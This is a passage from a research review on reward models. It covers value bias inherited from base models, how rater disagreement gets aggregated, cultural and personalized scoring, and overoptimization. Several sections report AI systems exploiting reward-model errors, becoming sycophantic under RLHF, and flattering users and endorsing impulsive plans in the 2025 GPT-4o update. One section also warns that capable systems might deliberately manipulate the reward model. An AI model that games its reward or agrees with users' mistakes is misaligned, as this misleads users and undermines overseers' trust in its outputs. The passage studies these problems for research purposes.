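Some of this disagreement comes from the base model, the language model that developers start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied its influence using word lists that psychologists had compiled. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", are about individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", are about relationships.

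The researchers asked ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical convention. Llama-based models still favored communion words, but less strongly than Gemma-based models did. On average, the ten best answers included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with five and none for Gemma-based ones.

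Public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in the base models. They found it in the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma assign to each word, before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions.

They also compared larger versions by running the formula for training against a reward backwards. Given any two language models, it yields the score that would turn one into the other:

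r(y) = β log[π₂(y) / π₁(y)] + constant

Here π₁(y) and π₂(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. The ratio can be very large for words that neither model would use, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, the score that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

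The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. One pair of reward models learned from about 77,000 comparisons in Skywork, a public collection, and other pairs learned from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons in a separate collection. The researchers rescored the whole vocabulary every 1,000 training steps.

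With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and never closed. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the gap largely disappeared only with about 100,000 comparisons or more.

That amount is modest for a large developer. Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2, so inherited values may matter most for smaller developers and for subjects that few comparisons cover. But 100,000 comparisons did not always remove the inherited differences. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, favored communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the other two after training on the largest set. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to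 preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its values too.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one-word answers to an odd question, a case that raters' comparisons of full answers rarely cover. It shows that reward models trained on identical comparisons can still favor different things, but not how much this changes the ranking of ordinary answers.

### When 60% gain and 40% lose more

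More comparisons can reduce the influence of the base model, but they can't resolve disagreements among raters. The reward model still has to combine the raters' choices into a single score.

Suppose an outcome would give 60% of people a gain of 1 and the other 40% a loss of 5, compared with leaving things as they are. If everyone chooses according to their own payoff, 60% choose the outcome. But the average payoff is negative:

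0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices fits only the 60% preference for the outcome over the status quo. The training loss is lowest when the model scores the outcome log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the status quo. How much the minority loses does not affect this number.

| Loss to each person in the 40% | Share choosing the outcome | Score gap | Average payoff |
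|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.41 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.41 | −1.4 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.41 | −19.4 |

People's choices are not perfectly consistent, and the inconsistency can indicate how much they stand to gain or lose. Suppose 60% of people would gain 1 from an outcome and 40% would lose 5, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their payoffs as scores. The gainers then choose the outcome over the status quo 73% of the time, and the losers do so less than 1% of the time. Together they choose it 44% of the time, so the reward model correctly scores the status quo higher. But if every payoff were three times as large, the gainers would almost always choose the outcome, and the overall share would rise to 57%. The reward model would then score the outcome higher, even though its average payoff would be −4.2.

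*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

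The researchers call a student's income "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. A rater's identity is also hidden context in most datasets.

The average payoff may also be the wrong standard. Averaging requires measuring one person's loss in the same unit as another's gain, and it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But developers who pool comparisons may adopt a standard close to majority choice without noticing.

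### What a pooled score learns

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that uses each option's average share of wins against the others. With more than two options, this ranking can differ from what the majority prefers. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give every option its own score.

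Adding a third option to the example shows the effect. Suppose that everyone would lose 1 from it.

| Option | Payoff to the 60% | Payoff to the 40% | Average payoff | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New outcome | +1 | −5 | −1.4 | 60% |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Third option | −1 | −1 | −1 | 20% |

With the third option included, the status quo gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer the new outcome. The status quo wins every comparison with the third option, while the new outcome loses some because the minority prefers the third option to it. A reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

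Here the option with the best average payoff gets the highest score, but only by luck. If the minority lost 1.1 instead of 5, everyone would make the same choices and the scores would stay the same, but the new outcome would have the best average payoff, at +0.16.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average payoff from such comparisons, however many there are. A method can recover it in some cases, for example if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. That is plausible when the departures come from carelessness, but not when an outcome helps one group and harms another. Fitting scores to payoffs that people report directly would recover the average if the reports were accurate.

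Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The pooled choices can form this cycle even when each person is consistent, for example if three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB.

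The Bradley-Terry model could predict 67% on every pair only if A scored 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. Those gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because they start and end at A's score. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which predicts 50% on every pair. Even the best ranking of the three answers matches people's choices only 56% of the time, while a predictor that treated each pair separately would reach 67%. Limiting a reward model to one score per answer can therefore keep it below the accuracy limit.

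Dong and colleagues show that representing answers in more detail can make this problem worse. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, then computes a score from the list. If the list is too crude to tell two answers apart, they get the same score even when people clearly prefer one. A more detailed list reduces that error but can expose more circular preferences, which no score can fit. In experiments with people's preferences among jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. These experiments used ready-made text encoders, so it is uncertain how much of a large reward model's error comes from circular preferences.

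### Accuracy by country and group

If a reward model mostly learns the preferences of whoever supplied its comparisons, it should predict some groups' choices better than others'. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with participants from seven countries in the PRISM dataset. The researchers took a general reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and trained it further on each country's comparisons. They then tested it on people from the same country whose choices they had left out of the training.

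| Country | General reward model | Further training on the country's comparisons | Best version of their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

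The general reward model did little better than guessing for Mexico, while its accuracy for South Africa was 12 points higher. These differences show no obvious cultural pattern, since New Zealand is near the bottom and South Africa is at the top. PRISM has only 1,500 participants, 600 of them from the United States and the United Kingdom, so each country's test depends on few people. Participants also chose their own topics, and the responses compared in some countries may have been closer in quality.

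Further training raised average accuracy by 3.5 points, but some of this gain may not have come from learning national preferences. The general reward model may also have had little training on short answers and controversial subjects like PRISM's, and comparisons from any country would have helped with those. In the *PEBS* test, a larger reward model trained on choices from all countries together matched the choices of held-out people 64.0% of the time, about as often as the best country-specific models here.

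The researchers' own method focuses on preferences distinctive to a country. It drops comparisons that the general model already predicts correctly and gives less weight to those that the general model gets most confidently wrong, since these may be rater errors. Without this weighting, average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because the reward model learned only from cases where the general model was wrong. Much of what a reward model has to learn about a country's preferences is common to other countries too.

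Other studies compare reward models with opinion surveys. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven older public reward models score each possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The match varied more between models than between groups, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order (average correlation 0.67). Their scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education.

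That result is surprising and may be partly an artifact. Scores reflect which answer raters would prefer, not what share of people hold an opinion. If a reward model's scores are close together, they will produce nearly equal percentages, so the model will match any group whose members are evenly divided.

Average scores can also mislead, because a group can receive lower scores while the model still ranks answers as the group's members would. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average score between demographic groups for every reward model tested. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a better-controlled test of the 8-billion-parameter public Skywork model that did poorly on Arena's votes. The researchers changed only the race or gender mentioned in a request, and the same answer scored systematically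 higher when the request mentioned a white or male person.

This bias does not affect which answer scores highest if every answer to a request gains the same amount. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the request it was scoring. This matters more in practice, because training a chatbot with this reward model can teach it to answer people differently based on their race or gender.

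### Telling the model whose preferences to predict

A reward model needn't give an option the same score for everyone. It can take information about a person as an extra input and predict that person's choice.

A short description of a group is not enough to make a reward model match that group better, at least for older models. Elle told reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, or put a description of the person before the question, and in most cases the match did not improve.

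Learning from a person's past choices is more promising, but tests of it often favor the method. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a widely used benchmark built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It includes only people with at least five comparisons, requests that a language model classified as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five model judges disagreed. This left 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. The selection makes sense for comparing methods, but the results don't measure how much personalization would help with ordinary requests. *P-GenRM* (2026), which uses this benchmark, describes a reward model that writes an evaluation for each user before giving a score, which makes scoring slower.

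Other tests use simulated people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used about 110,000 choices that GPT-4o made while simulating PRISM participants. A method can do well on such data by learning how GPT-4o portrays people.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from 52 countries returned two years after the original study and talked with four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one on each participant's own earlier ratings and another on everyone's ratings pooled together. A third received a written description of the participant, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot.

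Participants preferred both chatbots trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but the personalized one was only marginally better than the pooled one. Most of the benefit came from learning what a diverse group of people liked. The test may understate the benefit of personalization, since each person had supplied only a few dozen ratings and tastes may have changed in two years. The researchers also trained the chatbots directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants, it reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

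Tuning chatbots to a country's values has had mixed results. In *PLURAL* (2026), participants in a blind test preferred the tuned chatbot to the original 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which was not distinguishable from chance.

Even if a reward model predicted each person's judgments perfectly, developers would still have to decide how to combine the predictions when one answer has to serve everybody. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) made that decision explicit. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted statements that each group might accept. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. A formula then combined the predictions,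 and developers could set it to favor the highest average agreement, the highest agreement for the most dissatisfied member, or something in between.

More than 70% of the time, people preferred the resulting statements to those of a language model without this training. But changing the formula made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement, perhaps because a well-written compromise scores well on both. That kind of compromise isn't possible when an outcome gives 60% of people a gain of 1 and the rest a loss of 5.

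The method also assumes that different people's scores are comparable. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, but to train the reward model, the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons, which discards how far apart the ratings were. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores wouldn't change the training loss or which statement has the highest average, but it could change who counts as the most dissatisfied.

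### Reporting a spread of scores

When nobody knows who will read an answer, a reward model can still indicate that people would disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores, an approach they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

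Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the role of the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model.

One test used Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. Reward models were trained on the two sets combined, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. The predicted scores explained 53% of the total variation, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower share revealed the conflict between the two criteria.

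The researchers then used requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25.1% of the time. For a second version of their method, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, the rate was 32.1%. But when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The gain came from scoring contested answers cautiously, which the range made possible.

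A study of hate-speech classifiers suggests that modeling disagreement makes a classifier less confident in its errors but not more accurate. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained one classifier on majority votes and another with a separate output for each of 106 raters. When the classifiers were wrong about posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", average confidence was 71% for the first and 50% for the second. On all posts where raters disagreed, accuracy was 58% for the first and 55% for the second. Some of the error on these posts is unavoidable, because the majority vote of three raters on a contested post depends partly on chance, though the researchers treat the low accuracy as a failure of the methods.

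A range of scores doesn't show how much anyone would gain or lose. In the 60/40 example, the formula fits the choices whenever the difference between the averages is about a quarter of the combined spread, √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²). Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the outcome that 60% choose always gets the higher average, although its true average payoff is −1.4. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign of possible conflict, but they would have to ask the 40% how much they stand to lose.

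## Does the agreement survive when a system is trained to score well?

Agreement between a reward model and people usually weakens when developers select or train outputs to score well. At first, people prefer the higher-scoring outputs. Past some point, the score keeps rising while human approval falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor predictor of this, because it is measured on ordinary outputs and optimization favors unusual ones.

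### Why high scores attract errors

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. In a random pair of answers, the one with the higher score is better 75% of the time. If a developer generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is on average about 3.3 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Half of that lead is quality and half is error, so the reward model overrates the chosen answer by about 1.7 standard deviations, even though its errors average zero across all answers.

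Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

In this case, stronger selection still improves the chosen answer, though by less than its score suggests. Approval falls only if there is another problem, such as errors that are worst among the highest-scoring answers.

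For example, suppose one answer in a thousand contains an impressive but false citation, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. Only about one ordinary pair in 500 would include one, so the flaw would barely affect accuracy on a held-out test. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate will choose such an answer whenever one appears.

### Best-of-n, step by step

Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers, which makes some answers much more common without changing the language model itself. An answer that outscores a share u of the model's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, because it has n chances to appear and must beat the other n − 1 candidates. With 64 candidates, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes 2.5 times as likely, while one at the 90th percentile becomes one-twelfth as likely.

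Researchers measure how far this moves the outputs with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. (The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues subtract from the score contains the same log ratio.) Averaging the logarithm of n × u^(n−1) over the selected answers gives

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 64 candidates, the distance is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. It depends only on the number of candidates, whatever the reward model has learned, as long as no two answers tie.

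| Answers generated | Distance from the original model | Chance that the false citation wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | Almost 100% |

Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 3 to the distance but makes the false citation ten times as likely to win.

### Summaries that people stopped liking

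OpenAI's 2020 research on summaries provides an early and clear case with language models. Stiennon and colleagues trained several systems against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the original system. Raters then compared each system's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predictions went with lower approval. The most heavily trained system's summaries were long, odd and poor, although they still gave the rough gist of the posts they summarized.

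Other measures have the same problem as learned reward models. The researchers also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

They also measured agreement on pairs of summaries that both came from their final 6.7-billion-parameter system. This system was not overoptimized, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time even after an adjustment for length.

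| Agreement between | Before training against the reward model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| A rater and the larger reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| A rater and the smaller reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |

The larger reward model's 7-point drop in agreement is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement between raters appears to drop more, but few raters judged the same pairs, so that drop is only about 1.6 standard errors. It suggests but does not establish that people also found the optimized summaries harder to tell apart.

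Harder pairs may also explain much of the reward model's drop. If the system had mainly learned to exploit the larger reward model's errors, the smaller one, which wasn't used to train this system, should have dropped less, but it lost 10 points. This isn't conclusive, because the two reward models learned from the same comparisons and share some errors. Agreement of 60.4% between raters is consistent with an accuracy limit from 60% to 73%, so 62.3% could be close to the best possible or more than 10 points below it.

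### A formula for the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored those answers with the large one.

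With d as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fit the large model's average score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty.) In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which is a distance of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

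They attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random error like that in the first example reduces the initial slope. The eventual decline comes mostly from outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Several other findings bear on how much warning a developer gets:

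- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was slower.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times didn't help, while four times as many comparisons did.
- There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons stand up to optimization equally well, however they reached that loss.
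- A larger language model gained less from optimization, since it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.
- Reinforcement learning covered much more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method says little about the other.

Given the third finding, held-out tests may still help a developer rank reward models by robustness, even though they don't show where the peak is.

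The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a reward model in place of people. The small reward models may share errors with it that people don't make, which would make the small models look safer than they are. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want, including cases where an output only appears good. They warn that the formulas may fail for more capable systems that deliberately manipulate the reward model.

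### More comparisons buy little extra room

Training methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for human approval. Correcting for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

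Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons reveal something about which answers are better. If K is the distance from the original model and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request, then

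gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, and here N is about 2pM. Once K exceeds log N, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, the useful number of candidates therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

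The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Leaving out the constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%.

To test the rule, the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When the labels had no noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gains. A plain logarithm fit the smallest model almost as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth. The pattern also held when added noise reversed about a third of the labels, which is close to the rate at which human raters disagree. But the theory treats answers as unrelated, and a real reward model can learn about one answer from another.

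### How training amplifies agreement with the user

Optimization doesn't exploit all errors equally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it makes a system more likely to agree with a user's mistake. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model.) The answer depends on whether agreeing answers are already overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For best-of-n, the exact result is

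change in the rate of agreement = n × Cov(A, u^(n−1))

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and u is again the share of answers it outscores. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of u^(n−1) than the others.

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β works similarly, since it ideally multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β). Suppose 20% of a system's answers agree with the user's mistake, the rest correct it, and the agreeing answers all score one point higher than the corrections. Training with β at 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to 40%. The share reaches 65% with β at 0.5 and 97% with β at 0.2. If the corrections scored one point higher instead, training with β at 1 would cut the share to 8%.

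Shapira and colleagues prove that the learned reward may not favor agreement on average, even when raters usually prefer agreeing answers and the Bradley-Terry model describes raters perfectly. The average score gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers equals the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing one, so a few strong preferences for disagreeing answers can outweigh many slight preferences for agreeing ones.

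Suppose all answers that agree with the user have the same score. Raters prefer them to four in five corrections 75% of the time, but the fifth correction is excellent, and raters choose it over an agreeing answer 99.5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 60% of all comparisons. Ordinary corrections score 1.10 points lower than agreeing answers and excellent ones 5.29 points higher, so the average correction scores 0.18 points higher. If half of the system's answers initially agreed with users, training with β at 1 would cut that to about 2%, because the system would learn to produce the excellent corrections.

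Now suppose that all corrections score the same, and that one in five agreeing answers loses to them 99.5% of the time, while the other agreeing answers win 75% of the time. Agreeing answers again win 60% of comparisons and score 0.18 points lower on average. But the same training now raises agreement from 50% to about 71%, because the system learns to avoid the bad answers and keeps agreeing. Only very light training would reduce agreement. The effect of strong optimization depends on which answers score highest, so neither the raters' overall preference nor the average score is enough to predict it.

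Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models score agreeing answers higher than corrections when the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. In a separate test, best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

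The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so some of the gap may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement.

### When one correction creates another problem

A developer who discovers a bias can subtract a penalty for it from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which this reduced the bias but damaged the system. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public Skywork reward model, using three levels of length penalty.

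| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

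The researchers explain this as a shift in training pressure from length to confidence, another feature that reward models score highly. A strong enough length penalty could also encourage overconfidence even if the reward model didn't score confident answers higher, because removing expressions of doubt is an easy way to shorten an answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but in both cases the length correction has a side effect that a test of length would miss.

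The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of outputs can reliably detect this. It constructs four cases in which the reward model, the correction and every test result are identical, even if the tester knows each output's true quality. The cases differ only in the starting language model. After training, one system has improved cleanly, another has improved but gained a new bias, a third has only exchanged one bias for another, and the fourth has become worse without gaining a new bias. Testing the trained systems distinguishes these outcomes if the tester measures true quality and the right side effects. None of the 30 published corrections the paper reviews came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

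### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The following month, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

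The results of OpenAI's standard tests and of a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model.

The company did not publish measurements showing how much of the change came from the ratings, but the ratings are a plausible cause. A person who rates an answer in ChatGPT usually also wrote the request and may believe any mistake it contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models learn more sycophancy from such people than from independent raters, but they haven't tested this. If the users in the trial liked being agreed with for the same reason, the trial could not have been an independent check.

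### Which remedies still need people?

The most direct way to deal with unfamiliar outputs is to collect new comparisons that include them. Developers train the system for a while, ask people to compare its new outputs, update the reward model and continue training. Stiennon and colleagues did this after their earlier reward model failed. They trained a new one on data that included about 12,000 comparisons involving outputs from systems trained against the earlier model.

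Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit with their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final score rises by β × d × log k. A single round gains β × d at the distance where its score peaks, so splitting that distance into four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Fresh comparisons also don't prevent the first kind of error, because choosing the highest score still favors outputs whose scores are too high by chance. Each round also needs new human judgments, which are harder to make accurately if outputs become more persuasive without becoming better.

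Ensembles, which need fewer people, consist of several reward models. Developers trust an output less when the models' scores differ, for example by using the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and other cautious scoring methods among the partial remedies. An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members share. On the optimized summaries from 2020, the two reward models agreed 71.4% of the time. Combined with their accuracies, this implies that both gave the higher score to the summary the rater had rejected in roughly a quarter of comparisons. Some of those raters probably held a minority view, but where the reward models were wrong, comparing their scores would not have revealed the error.

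Limiting drift is the least expensive option, and developers can do it without any new comparisons, but the effect is modest. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. It halted training at a shorter distance but did not make the outputs any better at that distance, though it might do more with other settings. A limit is useful only if developers know roughly where the peak is. The theory from Aouad and colleagues describes how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons, but does not give its value for a particular system. To find the peak, someone has to judge optimized outputs by a standard other than the reward model's score.

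Some training methods don't enforce such a limit reliably. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that preference training can push an image generator toward pictures unlike any it originally learned to make, which damages their quality. Their remedy adds a term that pulls the generator toward the images people preferred. The term reuses existing comparisons, so training requires no further judgments.

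Penalties for known biases also run without people once developers have built them, but they need a program to detect the bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes, but have not yet tested it in training. For this penalty, the program must recognize when an answer agrees with a user's mistake. A system trained against that program could also learn to exploit its errors, for instance by endorsing a mistake through selective framing instead of open agreement.

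People can therefore judge far fewer outputs than the reward model scores, but they still need to judge some. For questions with checkable answers, such as trivia or arithmetic, a program can do some of the judging. For the rest, developers need people to compare outputs from the trained system, including on qualities that nobody was trying to change.

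## Do learned evaluators match experts on professional work?

A person needs a few minutes at most to compare two short chatbot answers, but an expert can take more than an hour to compare two legal memos or financial forecasts, so an automatic evaluator would save far more time on professional work. OpenAI trained an evaluator to compare whole pieces of such work, and it agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with each other. AI models come much closer to matching experts when they check work against a detailed list of requirements, but experts do much of the judging when they write the list.

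### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could do the work of professionals in 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing, journalism and real estate. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

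Experts in the relevant occupation then compared the AI models' work with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. They read the request and the reference files, ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every AI model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

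The experts could sometimes have guessed which company's model produced the work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The study also shows how much time an automatic evaluator could save. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, but an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a task's output for the first time. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

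model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. The researchers use GPT-5's 39% win rate for w, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 11% less than the 404 minutes that the professional would need alone. If review took no time, the saving would be 38%.

A professional who has just received GPT-5's work needs to know whether it is good enough to use. A grader that only compares deliverables would not be sufficient, because the professional has nothing to compare the work with, and a reward model's score has no meaningful zero point from which to judge it.

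### How good is 66% agreement?

OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons in the experts' place. The paper doesn't describe the training data or say whether the grader gives each deliverable a score, as a reward model does. But a grader trained to compare work as experts do is more direct evidence about reward models than a general AI model following instructions would be.

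The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a faster and cheaper proxy for experts but do not consider it a full substitute.

Both figures give partial credit for ties. A judgment counts as 1 if the AI model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's judgment H and the grader's judgment A,

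agreement = 1 − |H − A|

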